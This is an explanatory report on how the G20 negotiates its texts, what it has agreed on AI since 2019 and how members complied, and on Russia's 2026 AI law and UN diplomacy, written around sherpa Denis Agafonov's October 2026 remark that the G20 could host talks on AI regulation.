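# Russia's G20 sherpa on the G20 as a forum for AI regulation (October 2026)

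## How the G20 works and how its declarations are written

The Group of Twenty (G20) is a forum in which 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union agree on joint political texts, mostly about the world economy. On 2 October 2026, after two days of talks in Washington on the text for that year's summit, Russian journalists asked Russia's negotiator, Denis Agafonov, whether countries could use the G20 to reach an agreement on artificial intelligence (AI). He replied that it "would probably be a suitable platform for discussion", according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik's English-language report, *G20 Could Become Platform for Discussing AI Regulation* (2026). He doubted that such a fast-moving field would fit into familiar legal frameworks.

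### Members and presidency

The G20 began in 1999 as a meeting of finance ministers and central bank governors. Members' presidents and prime ministers began holding G20 summits during the 2008 financial crisis. Members account for roughly 80% of the world's GDP, 75% of its exports and 60% of its population, according to the *G20@20 Review Final Report* (2025), a review by South Africa's G20 Presidency of the first cycle of leaders' summits. The membership has grown only once, when the African Union joined in 2023.

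The chair, or presidency, changes every year. According to the G20's website, the 19 countries form five groups of at most four, and each new chair comes from a different group. The United States took over on 1 December 2025, and the United Kingdom follows in 2027. The past, present and next chairs form a "troika" that is meant to maintain continuity from year to year. Fewer than half the members told the South African reviewers that it had been effective at following up past commitments.

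The country that holds the G20 presidency sets the agenda, invites the guests, chairs the meetings and writes the first draft of the leaders' text. The United States began its 2026 presidency by cutting the working groups on the political side of the G20 from 15 to four, according to the Stimson Center's *G20 and Global Governance Innovation E-Consultation Synthesis Report* (2026). The four groups cover regulation and growth, energy supply, new technologies, and trade.

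The G20 has no charter, founding treaty or permanent secretariat, and its commitments are not legally binding. A government that ignores a G20 promise faces embarrassment at most. South Africa's G20 Presidency found that only one member in five rated the G20 effective at carrying out and monitoring what it had agreed. Some members nevertheless opposed tighter monitoring, arguing that governments agree to things in the G20 because the commitments are non-binding. That seems right, and it matters for AI because looser promises make it easier to get the United States, China, the EU and Russia to agree to the same text.

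### From expert groups to a leaders' declaration

Each G20 leader has a personal representative, called a sherpa, who negotiates the summit texts on the leader's behalf. Agafonov has been Vladimir Putin's sherpa since May 2026. The G20 has two tracks. Sherpas run the one that deals with the digital economy and the more political subjects, while finance ministries and central banks run the other.

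According to Danny Bradlow's *The G20* (2025), the presidency begins by writing "issues notes" that set out unfinished business from earlier years and any new topics it wants to add. Working groups of officials discuss the notes, and their chairs report upwards. The ministers' deputies then try to narrow the disagreements before the ministers meet. If all the ministers agree, they issue a joint communiqué; otherwise, the minister in the chair issues a summary of the meeting. The two tracks together hold more than 100 meetings in a normal year.

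The ministerial texts feed into the joint declaration that leaders adopt at their summit. In the 2026 cycle, the sherpas first met on 15 and 16 December 2025. Expert consultations and ministerial talks followed, and US officials turned the results into a draft. Negotiators call it the Doral declaration, after the resort near Miami that will host the summit on 14 and 15 December 2026. The sherpas mainly discussed this draft at their third meeting, on 1 and 2 October. Agafonov called that round decisive because the earlier meetings had been partly preliminary, according to the Russian daily Kommersant's article *На пути к саммиту G20 все идет по плану* ("On the way to the G20 summit everything is going to plan", 2026).

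At this stage sherpas work slowly through the draft, looking for passages where they differ, in substance or only in wording. When South Africa surveyed finance ministries and central banks in 2025 about their own communiqués, a large majority said drafting took too much time. Texts tend to grow as each government adds its sentence, so some officials suggested that anyone who wants to add text should have to propose a cut of equal length. Others complained that delegations spend the sessions typing comments they could have sent beforehand.

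Agafonov made his remark late in the drafting process. By early October the ministers' agreements were already in the draft. A sherpa can still ask for a new paragraph at that point, but a new subject would lack the months of expert work that normally go into a G20 text. It would also have to fit into a document that the United States was drafting and wanted to keep short.

### What one member can block

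The G20 decides by consensus. A panel of former and serving sherpas and other experts defined consensus as the absence of any objection, and added the negotiators' rule that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed". South Africa's G20 Presidency attached the panel's report to its review.

The absence-of-objection test lets a single government strike out a sentence it dislikes. The second rule lets it hold up a paragraph it supports in order to win something elsewhere in the text, so an AI paragraph could fail because of a dispute over energy or trade. Disagreements can last for years, as with reform of the World Trade Organization. Leaders acknowledged in 2018 that the trading system had shortcomings, and successive presidencies have worked on reform since, but members still disagree about what to change.

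Dissent does not always kill a text. After the United States announced in 2017 that it would leave the Paris climate agreement, the other leaders used the Hamburg summit to declare the agreement irreversible and reaffirm their own commitment to it. The Johannesburg summit of 2025 went further. The US delegation stayed away and declined to join the declaration, and the leaders who were there adopted it anyway, as the Atlantic Council recounts in *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*. Whether that was consensus depends on whether a refusal from outside the room counts as an objection. Nobody has written the rule down in enough detail to settle it, which is one price of having no charter. (Agafonov appealed to the same principle in October 2026 when he objected to the US decision to leave South Africa out of that year's meetings.)

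When members cannot agree on a joint declaration, the presidency can issue a chair's statement, also called a chair's summary. Unlike a joint declaration, which commits every member politically, a chair's statement commits only the country that issues it, even if nearly all the other members agreed with most of it. It can set out where members agreed and disagreed, and some finance officials value it as a way to show what the great majority wanted when one or two members would not agree. Others warned South Africa's G20 Presidency that frequent use would damage the G20's standing as a forum that works by consensus. A paragraph endorsing AI rules in a chair's statement would be evidence that many governments supported them, but only the chair's government would have put its name to it.

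### Four meanings of "an agreement on AI regulation"

The journalists in Washington asked about an agreement on AI, which could mean any of four things. The G20 has some experience with each, mostly from its work on tax.

- A binding treaty. States that join a treaty owe each other its performance under international law. The G20 is not set up to make treaties, but it can push members towards one that others have written. Around the time of the Cannes summit in 2011, G20 countries signed or promised to sign a convention on mutual assistance in tax matters, the work of the Council of Europe and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries.
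- Voluntary principles. Governments state what they think good policy looks like and each decides what to do about it. The G20's AI Principles of 2019 are of this kind. So are the Carolina Principles, which the United States promoted to G20 ministers in September 2026, as The Indian Express reported in *US urges G20 to adopt lighter AI regulation*.
- Technical standards. These are specifications detailed enough for different countries to apply in the same way. In 2014 G20 leaders endorsed the Common Reporting Standard, a framework under which tax authorities automatically exchange information with one another. A counterpart for AI might be a shared procedure for testing models before release.
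- A mandate to another body. Leaders name an institution, give it a task and ask for a result. In 2013 the G20 endorsed an OECD plan against companies that shift profits to low-tax countries. A package of 15 actions followed in 2015, and in 2021 more than 135 countries reached a deal on taxing the digital economy.

Leaders can agree on voluntary principles at a single summit, but a treaty or a detailed standard takes years, and most of the work happens outside the summit. The tax deal came eight years after the 2013 plan, and parts of it were still under negotiation in 2025.

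### A precedent: the bank capital rules

The clearest case of a G20 decision that led to enforceable rules comes from banking. Banks had entered the 2008 crisis with too little capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. At their Pittsburgh summit in September 2009, G20 leaders asked for a more resilient banking sector. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central bankers and bank supervisors, took on the work. It issued its response, known as Basel III, in parts between July 2009 and September 2010, according to the announcement of the committee's *Report to the G20 on response to the financial crisis*. The first part came out before the Pittsburgh summit, so the leaders were partly asking for work that the supervisors had already begun.

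The rules require a bank to hold top-quality capital equal to at least 4.5% of its assets, weighted by risk, plus a 2.5% buffer, for a total of 7%. The G20 Research Group, a University of Toronto team that tracks whether members keep their promises, listed these figures in its interim assessment. The earlier requirement was 2%, according to a law-firm update in Mondaq's *Blog Basel III*. A bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets must therefore hold $7 billion, up from $2 billion.

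The table shows who did what.

| Date | Step | Who took it |
|---|---|---|
| September 2009 | Mandate at Pittsburgh | G20 leaders |
| July and September 2010 | Agreement on the framework | Central bank governors and heads of supervision |
| November 2010 | Endorsement at Seoul | G20 leaders |
| December 2010 | Final details and publication | Basel Committee |
| From 2013 | Application to banks | National authorities |

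The leaders endorsed a framework that specialists had finished negotiating two months earlier. The Basel Committee (2010) settled the details of the rules text on 1 December, after the summit, and published it on 16 December (Mondaq, *Basel III the Nearly Full Picture*). The G20 supplied political weight. Its leaders requested the work, their summit served as a deadline, and in Seoul they publicly promised to "implement fully the new bank capital and liquidity standards". Nout Wellink, who chaired the committee, credited South Korea's leadership of the G20 with keeping the work on schedule. He was speaking in Seoul as a guest of the Korean authorities, which is a reason to discount his praise a little, but fifteen months from mandate to published rules is fast for an international negotiation.

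None of this was yet law. The Basel Committee has no legal personality, and under its charter "its decisions do not have legal force" (quoted in *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance*). Hervé Hannoun was deputy head of the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the committee, when he wrote *The Basel III Capital Framework* (2010). He called the Seoul endorsement a critical step, but said that the benefits would come once countries had put the rules into effect at home.

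That last stage worked because the Basel Committee had already produced two sets of capital standards and its members supervised banks in their own countries. A G20 mandate on AI could work the same way only if an organization were ready to write the rules and national regulators had the power to apply them to AI companies.

Even with those advantages, members moved at different speeds. A year after the summit, the G20 Research Group's *2010 Seoul G20 Final Compliance Report* (2011) gave full marks to 14 of the 20 members, which needed only to have started turning the standards into national rules. It rated five others, including Russia and the United States, as "work in progress" and gave Argentina a failing mark.

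## What the G20 agreed on AI from 2019 to 2025

G20 members had agreed on texts about AI for years before journalists put their question to Agafonov. Leaders first discussed AI at Buenos Aires in 2018, where they promised to continue work on it and other emerging technologies. A set of principles followed in 2019, and most later summits added a paragraph or two. These texts contain voluntary principles and promises to cooperate, but no binding law or technical standards.

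### The Osaka principles

Trade and digital economy ministers agreed on the principles in Tsukuba, Japan, on 8 and 9 June 2019 and annexed them to the G20's ministerial statement (2019). These were the G20's first principles for AI, according to *Result of the G20 Ibaraki-Tsukuba Ministerial Meeting on Trade and Digital Economy* in MIC Communication News, the Japanese communications ministry's newsletter. At the Osaka summit three weeks later, leaders promised in the G20's declaration (2019) to take a "human-centered approach" to AI and said they "welcome" the principles, which they described as non-binding.

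The ministers did not draft the principles themselves. They took them from a recommendation that the OECD had adopted on 22 May, less than three weeks earlier. All 36 OECD members signed it, along with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, according to CR International's *OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence adopted & inspirational for G20*. There are five principles:

- Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being. People who build and use AI should aim for results that benefit people and the planet, such as less inequality.
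- Human-centred values and fairness. They should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, and build in safeguards such as room for a human to decide.
- Transparency and explainability. People should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and anyone it harms should be able to challenge the result.
- Robustness, security and safety. Systems should not pose an "unreasonable safety risk". Developers should keep track of data and decisions so that others can check what a system did.
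- Accountability. Those who run an AI system answer for its proper functioning.

These duties fall on "AI actors", the OECD's term for organisations and people with an active role in the life of an AI system. A second section of the annex recommends that governments fund research, support data and computing infrastructure, set up controlled environments for testing, help displaced workers and cooperate internationally, including on "consensus-driven global technical standards".

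The G20 "supports" the first section but only "takes note of" the second, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging it without endorsing it. Governments therefore backed a list of duties for AI actors, mostly companies, but not the list addressed to themselves. The duties are also loose, because four of the five principles make what an AI actor must do depend on "the context", which leaves a lot of discretion to whoever describes that context.

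Six G20 countries had not signed the OECD text: China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. The G20 let them accept its substance without joining an OECD agreement. Russia, which is not an OECD member, accepted a text on human rights, "democratic values" and people's ability to contest an AI system's decisions. This is the best precedent for using the G20 as Agafonov suggested, because the United States, China, Russia and the EU all accepted the same text on AI. The precedent is limited because the OECD had already done the negotiating, the ministers kept the text non-binding, and all this happened before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

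India and South Africa both joined the consensus on the AI principles and later hosted summits that reaffirmed them, though some accounts cast doubt on their agreement. Stal writes in *AI and the G20* that the two countries boycotted the "Osaka Track" and its associated principles because they feared for their digital sovereignty and development. But they refused to sign a separate declaration on data flows and electronic commerce, not the AI principles.

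### How firm the leaders' promises were

Nothing in a G20 declaration is legally binding, so the verbs are the main clue to how far leaders have committed themselves, and welcoming something commits them to nothing. The G20 Research Group counts only pledges that are collective, precise, future-oriented and politically binding, as Kirton and Warren (2024) explain in *The Rio Summit's Solid Decision-Making Performance*. It counted the commitment to a human-centred approach in the Osaka sentence on AI, but put the "welcome" for the principles in brackets.

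The next three summits, in Riyadh, Rome and Bali, changed little on AI, and Stal describes them as reinforcing what was already there. The Rome text of 2021 went a little further, because leaders promised to act in their own countries. They wrote that they "will advance the implementation of the G20 AI Principles" with small businesses and start-ups in mind.

The New Delhi summit in September 2023 was the G20's first after the release of ChatGPT, and its declaration has a section on AI. Leaders promised to work together on "further discussions on international governance for AI" and said they "will pursue a pro-innovation regulatory/governance approach". They also listed matters that "must be addressed", including safety, human oversight, bias and "regulation", but did not say who should address them.

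The same declaration has a much firmer passage on crypto-assets. The Financial Stability Board, a body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators that G20 leaders set up in 2009, had written recommendations for regulating them. Leaders endorsed the recommendations and asked the board to promote their implementation worldwide. Nobody had prepared anything comparable on AI, so leaders could endorse only the 2019 principles.

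A year later, the G20's Rio declaration covered AI at greater length but in slightly weaker terms. Members had earlier said they "will pursue" an approach to AI, but now said they "will seek to promote" it, which committed them only to trying to encourage it. Leaders kept the line on international governance and added that talks should include the voices of developing countries. They recognised a role for the United Nations, reaffirmed a recommendation on AI ethics by UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, and looked forward to an AI task force under South Africa's presidency.

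The table compares the operative words of the three AI passages.

| Subject | New Delhi 2023 | Rio 2024 | Johannesburg 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2019 principles | "reaffirm" | "reaffirm" | "reaffirm" |
| Pro-innovation regulation | "will pursue" | "will seek to promote" | No promise |
| International governance for AI | "will work together to promote" further discussions | The same | Further discussions, but no mention of governance |
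| Role of the United Nations | No mention | "recognize" | "recognise" |
| New groups or programmes | None | "look forward to" a task force | "welcome" the task force's work and AI for Africa |

In the Johannesburg declaration (2025), G20 leaders dropped both the promise about regulation and the words "international governance for AI". They did "recall" what they had said about AI in New Delhi and Rio, so one could argue that the earlier promises still apply, but negotiators normally repeat a phrase they want to keep. Most of the new material concerned Africa. Leaders welcomed AI for Africa, a voluntary platform for cooperation between the G20 and the African Union, and encouraged access to computing power, training and data on the continent.

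The Atlantic Council judged the Johannesburg summit much more favorably. It argued in an article that the G20 had gone further there than at any previous summit in tying AI governance to sustainable development. It also quoted the leaders as insisting that AI be "human-centered" and "development-oriented", but neither phrase is in the declaration's paragraphs on AI. The Atlantic Council has a point about development, because the declaration is more specific on it than earlier ones were. But on regulation, which the question in Washington was about, the leaders committed to less than before.

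Close relatives of both phrases do occur in another text of that year, the chair's statement from the G20's *Digital Economy Working Group* (2025). It followed a meeting of digital ministers in Cape Town on 29 September and was the most detailed G20 document on AI of 2025. It covers deepfakes, open-source models, the environmental cost of AI, and tools for auditing how AI systems perform in real use. A year earlier, digital ministers meeting in Maceió, Brazil, had managed a joint text, the G20's ministerial declaration (2024). In Cape Town they did not, so the passages on auditing carry only South Africa's name. (The published version still contains a drafting comment from the EU about mismatched annexes.)

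### Johannesburg without the United States

The United States stayed away from the Johannesburg summit for reasons other than AI. Earlier in November 2025, President Donald Trump announced that no US official would attend, alleging that South Africa persecuted its white Afrikaner minority. South Africa's government rejects the allegation. The Atlantic Council attributed the absence partly to concerns about the host and partly to wider disagreements with the process, and noted that Washington planned to make AI a focus of its own summit in 2026.

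US officials also tried to stop the others from adopting a declaration, according to a report by the Indian news agency PTI in the Free Press Journal's *G20 Summit 2025* (2025). Argentina opposed the text too, according to allAfrica's *What Africa Stands to Gain from the Historic G20 Leaders' Declaration* (2025).

The United States agreed to the 2019 principles, under Trump's first administration, and to the AI passages from New Delhi and Rio. It did not agree to the Johannesburg passage, although most of the wording there comes from texts it had already approved. The next set of principles to go before G20 ministers, the Carolina Principles of September 2026, came from the United States.

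### Did members do what they promised?

Since the first leaders' summit in 2008, the G20 Research Group has checked whether members keep their promises. For each summit it picks a handful of promises and gives every member one of three scores: +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for none. It converts the average into a percentage by adding one and dividing by two. If every member complied only partially, the average would be 0 and the group would report 50%. A figure of 73% means an average score of +0.46, not that members kept 73% of a promise or that 73% of members kept it.

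Early results on digital commitments were poor. The group assessed five of the 28 core digital commitments made at summits up to 2018, and members averaged 57%, according to the Global Solutions Initiative's *G20 performance on the digital economy*. Three later assessments cover AI or closely related subjects.

| Summit | Promise | Period | Average | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome 2021 | Put the AI principles into practice, with small firms in mind | 1 November 2021 to 14 October 2022 | 73% | 0 |
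| New Delhi 2023 | Promote cooperation on AI and talks on its governance | 11 September 2023 to 10 October 2024 | 100% | +1 |
| Rio 2024 | Work with online platforms on transparency | 20 November 2024 to 5 November 2025 | 79% | 0 |

It would be easy to conclude that members, Russia included, took AI much more seriously after 2023. The scoring rules suggest otherwise.

The *2021 G20 Rome Summit Final Compliance Report* (Dawe, Dobson and Ignatov, 2022) gave a member +1 on the Rome promise only if it took strong action in all five areas of the annex's second section, the one the G20 had merely taken note of. Some of that action also had to help small firms or start-ups. Money, laws and new institutions counted, but speeches and attendance at meetings did not. Ten members scored +1, South Africa failed, and the other nine, including Russia, partially complied. The AI chapter put Russia below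 the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU, even though its lead analyst, Alexander Ignatov, worked at a Russian state academy in Moscow.

The New Delhi test was far easier. The leaders had promised to hold more discussions, and according to the *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024), a member needed one action to promote international cooperation on AI and one to further discussion of its international governance. Verbal affirmation could count. Argentina's evidence included a seminar on web accessibility and AI, a regional conference and a UN General Assembly resolution of March 2024, which was adopted by consensus, so any G20 country could have pointed to it. All 20 members assessed received full marks, compared with an average of 85% across the nine New Delhi promises that the G20 Research Group examined.

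The Rio figure does not cover AI. *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (Wu and Kaur, 2025) assessed 13 of the 174 commitments that Kirton and Warren had counted, and the only digital one was about online platforms. Members earned +1 for strong action in meetings with both the platforms and other interested groups. Russia and the United States each got 0. Wu and Kaur did not check whether members had sought to promote a pro-innovation approach to AI, as they had said they would.

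Such scores are useful for comparing members on the same promise in the same period, and for identifying governments that did nothing, as the group judged South Africa had after Rome. They are not evidence that the G20 caused anything, because most large economies were funding AI research and writing AI strategies in 2022 anyway. The tests for Rome and New Delhi were also too different to sensibly compare Russia's 0 on the first with its +1 on the second. The main objection to the scoring is that vague promises are easier to keep, so a summit can improve its compliance rate by promising less. In judging whether the G20 could regulate AI, I would put more weight on the 73% than on the 100%.

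### Nine years without an arms race

*The G20's quiet rebuttal to the AI arms race* (Turobov, 2025), from the Bennett School of Public Policy at the University of Cambridge, gives a more favourable view of the record. It describes an analysis of 71 official G20 documents, from China's presidency in 2016 to Brazil's in 2024. The language of competition, race and rivalry never appears in their discussion of AI governance. Every presidency wrote about AI as something that countries should handle together, through a pandemic, a war in Europe and worsening relations between the United States and China.

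Turobov also finds that each presidency built on the last. China placed AI within a "New Industrial Revolution" that needed joint effort. Germany added finance, Argentina added education, and Japan added the general principles. Italy brought in workers' rights, Indonesia looked at tourism and disaster response, and Brazil looked at bias in hiring. He takes this as evidence that members deliberately kept AI separate from their other disputes, and he argues that governments can return to the agreed texts when tensions ease.

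He acknowledges that the documents barely cover who owns AI systems, who profits from them or how much market power their makers hold. He also says that practical technical cooperation may be limited, and leaves open whether the principles will be implemented.

A more basic problem with inferring intentions from these documents is that cooperative language is to be expected whether or not members are cooperating. One objection is enough to remove a sentence from a joint text, and no government would agree to a paragraph describing itself as a rival in an AI race. Turobov partly answers this by noting that the same documents acknowledge economic tensions and the war in Ukraine. The Johannesburg declaration, which came after the period he studied, even opens with a reference to "rising geopolitical and geo-economic competition". So leaders can write about conflict when they want to, and they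 have kept it out of the AI paragraphs. But mentioning an AI race would single out two members, which a general remark about competition does not do.

His study is good evidence that AI has been an easy subject for G20 drafters, but weaker evidence that it would stay easy if a text required the United States or China to give something up.

### Proposals for a standing G20 body

Some scholars want the G20 to do more on AI than issue declarations. Jelinek, Kerimi and Wallach proposed a permanent G20 committee on AI in *Coordinating Committee for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the T20, the network of think tanks that advises the G20, during Saudi Arabia's presidency in 2020. The committee would coordinate work on "cyber-physical threats", where software failures or attacks cause physical damage, and on long-term structural imbalances. They chose the G20 largely because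 of its international influence.

Jelinek and colleagues base one of their arguments for a coordinating body on the nature of AI. In the version of the brief on the Global Solutions Initiative's website, they describe AI as a collection of different technologies whose risks vary by use, industry and region. They argue that existing rules do not match that complexity and cannot keep up with the speed of change. This mismatch makes coordination urgent, in their view, because ethics, industry standards, laboratory practice and government policy all have to move together. Agafonov voiced a similar doubt about ordinary legal frameworks in 2026, but he did not propose a committee.

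The main obstacle is that G20 leaders do not want standing bodies. In Rio they called the G20 "a Leaders-led and informal group" and said it "should remain so". Instead they accept groups like South Africa's AI task force, which one presidency sets up and the next decides whether to keep. A committee that each new presidency could end could hardly coordinate anything over ten years.

That objection is serious, but the Financial Stability Board offers a possible way around it. Leaders created the board outside the G20's own structure, with its own secretariat, and have given it work ever since. However, they did so during a financial crisis and could build on an existing forum of finance officials and regulators, whereas a new AI committee would have much less to start from.

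A G20 committee would also leave out most of the world's governments. Discussing the 2023 code of conduct from the G7's Hiroshima process, Chris Alden, a professor of international relations at the London School of Economics, lists the familiar complaints about "club governance": too few countries take part, blocs form, and outsiders may set up parallel organisations. These complaints apply less to the G20, since it includes China, India, Russia and the African Union, but an Asian or Latin American country outside the group would still have no vote on rules that its companies might have to follow.

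## Russia's approach to AI rules before October 2026

Russia's first law devoted to AI had been in force for a month when Agafonov answered the journalists' question in Washington. He cited the law and the regulations that officials still had to write under it. The law is binding but requires little of most companies. Abroad, Russia had supported voluntary principles and new forums for discussion, and its diplomats wanted the United Nations at the centre of that work.

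### A law to promote Russian models

President Vladimir Putin signed Law No. 243-FZ, on supporting the development of AI technologies, in July 2026. It appeared on the official portal on 26 July, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026). The law's aims, according to an explanatory note, were faster development of large AI models, technological independence, and the safety of individuals, society and the state. AI development had been the stated goal since at least October 2019, when Putin approved the *National Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

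The law applies only to "large foundation models". These must serve as a basis for other programs, handle many different tasks and have at least 1 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), according to the law firm Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026). ChatGPT, China's DeepSeek and the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT qualify, according to another firm, Firm.One, in *Закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ* ("The law on support for AI technologies", 2026). A website's recommendation system does not qualify. Large models make up about 17% of the world AI market, according to an estimate cited by Kirill Chernovol, a researcher at the Gaidar Institute in Moscow, in the institute's *Kirill Chernovol commented on the adoption of the AI law in Russia* (2026).

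The first version of the bill was much stricter. It covered the whole AI market, banned some cross-border AI services and set out who would be liable when AI caused harm. A presidential council on civil law objected that parts of it contradicted the Civil Code and undermined copyright, according to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By late June the drafters had cut the text to 13 articles and dropped compulsory labels on AI-generated content, as the Russian news site www1.ru reported in *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026). The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed the shorter bill on 8 July.

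Its main tool is two official statuses for Russian models, "sovereign" and "national". To qualify for either, a model must be developed by a company in which the Russian state, or Russian citizens with no other nationality, control more than half the votes. The model must also run in Russian-owned data centres inside Russia and pass a check that it complies with Russian law and with "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

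A sovereign model must be entirely Russian, and its developer must be able to reproduce its entire development, including training. A national model can include foreign components if they have an open-source licence. This is a large concession, because many Russian companies build on open Chinese models such as Alibaba's Qwen.

Developers who obtain a status can receive state support and train their models on government data. They can also train on copyrighted works without asking the owners if they obtained a copy lawfully or the work is publicly accessible without technical barriers, according to the law firm sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026). In return, these developers take on a few duties, though still more than other companies have.

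| Who | Duties from 1 March 2027 |
|---|---|
| Developers of sovereign or national models | Take security measures, set operating rules and keep technical documentation |
| Providers of any large foundation model | Tell users who owns the output, and make it possible to label the output as AI-generated |
| Online platforms with more than 500,000 Russian users a day | Let users add such a label |
| Developers of smaller or single-purpose models | None |

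The labels are optional for the person who posts the content. The security duties apply only to developers who have applied for and received a certain status, so a developer who never applies doesn't have them. The law provides for liability if companies break its rules, but the authorities had not set any penalties when sl.legal published its summary on 3 August.

One provision could prove restrictive because it lets the government limit certain uses to sovereign or national models. Interfax mentions government information systems as a sensitive area. If the government extended the list to banking or health care, foreign products would lose those markets. Companies already using other models in such a sector on 1 March 2027 could keep them until 1 September 2032, as long as the data stayed in Russia. www1.ru reported that the bill did not ban foreign models or restrict access to them in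 general. The law also forbids restrictions on international cooperation in AI, according to the Russian business news agency Prime in *В России с 1 сентября вступили в силу положения о регулировании ИИ* ("Provisions on AI regulation took effect in Russia on 1 September", 2026).

The law mainly promotes Russian AI. Denuo likewise described the text the Duma passed as a framework that is mainly an incentive. The law is better described as industrial policy than as regulation, at least until the government publishes its list of reserved uses.

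### What officials left for later

Ivan Lebedev, a deputy minister of digital development, said the government would add six regulations to the law, according to mosregtoday.ru's *Минцифры раскрыло планы по развитию регулирования ИИ* ("The digital ministry has revealed its plans for AI regulation"). The regulations will determine most of the law's practical effect, as they cover subjects including the check on moral values, the uses reserved for Russian models and access to training data.

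None of this was settled on 2 October. The digital ministry published a package of draft rules for public comment only in November, as the technology news site CNews reported in *Минцифры предложило правила для развития ИИ в России* ("The digital ministry has proposed rules for AI development in Russia", 2026). Under the drafts, an institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences would test each model, the security agencies would have to approve the application, and a government commission would decide.

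The criteria for national status would require developers to own the rights to a model's trained parameters, architecture and source code, sources told Kommersant for its article *Модель поведения* ("Model of behaviour"). Timofey Voronin, who manages an AI analytics project, told the newspaper that this would rule out about 90% of Russian companies that make AI products.

Chernovol pointed out that the law adopts a "risk-based approach", which normally means stricter rules for more dangerous uses, but sets no levels of risk and gives no method for assessing them. It also does not settle who pays for damage that AI causes. The EU and Kazakhstan, among others, already classify AI systems by risk. Russia therefore had no model of its own to put forward in any G20 discussion of safety thresholds or liability.

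Firm.One noted in July that officials were still working on a separate bill about the areas in which AI may be used. The bill's title is almost the same as the stricter draft's, so some of the rules the government dropped in June could come back.

Natalya Kasperskaya, who heads the software company InfoWatch and lobbies for the Russian IT industry, accused the law's drafters of "fundamentally ignoring security issues" and of protecting two companies, Sberbank and Yandex. She also complained that the law gives citizens almost no protection against automated decisions about their rights. bne IntelliNews quoted her in *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026), which argues that the law inadvertently shows how little sovereign AI Russia has. Novaya Gazeta Europe found that, of the five main Russian models, only Sberbank's GigaChat was not built on Qwen. Both outlets are critical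 of the Kremlin's record, but Yandex confirms in its own documentation that its model started from Qwen's parameters.

Russian companies have far less to spend than American ones, which undercuts the claim by Sergey Boyarsky, who chairs the Duma's information policy committee, that the AI race is between China, the United States and Russia. Russian companies have between $1.5 billion and $2.5 billion in total for AI hardware, according to bne IntelliNews, while four American companies planned capital spending of at least $635 billion for 2026. This weakness helps explain why Russian diplomats talk so much about equal access to the technology.

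### The United Nations as the preferred forum

In 2025 the UN General Assembly created two AI bodies, neither of which makes binding rules. A scientific panel of 40 experts will report every year on the evidence about AI's opportunities and risks, and governments will discuss cooperation at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

The Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2 in February 2026. The United States, which had insisted on a recorded vote, and Paraguay voted against. The United States called both bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Russia voted in favour, as did China and America's allies in Europe and Asia, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. Ukraine abstained because of the expert Russia had nominated. Its delegate said this person had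 a possible conflict of interest, citing close links to Russian institutions and a role in managing a leading state-owned bank.

Deputy Foreign Minister Alexander Alimov presented Russia's position at the first Global Dialogue on AI governance, in Geneva in July 2026. He welcomed the Dialogue as a specialised UN platform and praised the move away from "semi-closed meetings of a narrow group of states" (Russian state agency TASS, *Russia welcomes launch of Global Dialogue on AI governance*). The Foreign Ministry then reaffirmed its support for the UN's "central role" in building a fair system of cooperation on AI (Sputnik's Chinese-language service, *俄外交部：俄罗斯认为联合国在全球合作使用人工智能方面发挥着核心作用* ["Russia considers that the UN plays a central role in global cooperation on using AI"], 2026).

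Alimov's main reason was the concentration of AI capacity. Citing a report by UN experts, he said that the United States and China hold 90% of the world's AI capacity, while developing countries have less than 2% of the data centres. He thought it extremely difficult to build an equal system of cooperation under those conditions, according to the newspaper Nezavisimaya Gazeta in *В МИД РФ обратили внимание, что 90% мощностей в области ИИ сконцентрированы* ("Russia's Foreign Ministry notes that 90% of AI capacity is concentrated", 2026). He also said that AI should serve all countries, not a narrow circle of states and corporations, the state news agency RIA Novosti reported in *Отдельные страны и компании не должны монополизировать ИИ, заявили в МИД* ("Individual countries and companies must not monopolise AI, says Foreign Ministry", 2026).

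The complaint about concentration is fair, and many developing countries share it. It also suits Russia, which has the same vote as the United States in the UN General Assembly but far less computing power.

Alimov also told the same meeting that Russia was ready to share its scientists, technology and energy with countries that wanted "sovereign" AI of their own, according to TASS's *Russia ready to share scientific, energy potential for AI development*. It is doubtful how much Russia could supply. Its data centres have a combined capacity of 1.2 to 1.7 gigawatts, about as much as xAI's single campus near Memphis, and bne IntelliNews reported that utilities around Moscow were refusing to connect new ones.

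### The BRICS statement of July 2025

Russia's fullest commitment on AI before October 2026 was one it shared with its partners in BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. In July 2025 their leaders issued a *Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a set of voluntary guidelines. The BRICS leaders made four points that recur in Russian speeches:

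- The UN should be at the core of AI governance, and countries must avoid "fragmentation and duplication" of effort "at all costs".
- Every country has the right to set its own rules for AI within its borders. The leaders call this digital sovereignty.
- Every country also has the right to develop and use AI, and international cooperation should make it easier to obtain the technology and its "critical components".
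- Technical standards must not become a barrier that keeps smaller companies and developing economies out of the market.

The third point would help Russia because sanctions have barred it from buying Nvidia's advanced AI chips since 2022. bne IntelliNews reported that unofficial imports had shrunk from thousands of servers in 2024 to dozens in 2026. The second point would protect Russia's check on moral values, because no foreign government could object to how Russia screens models at home.

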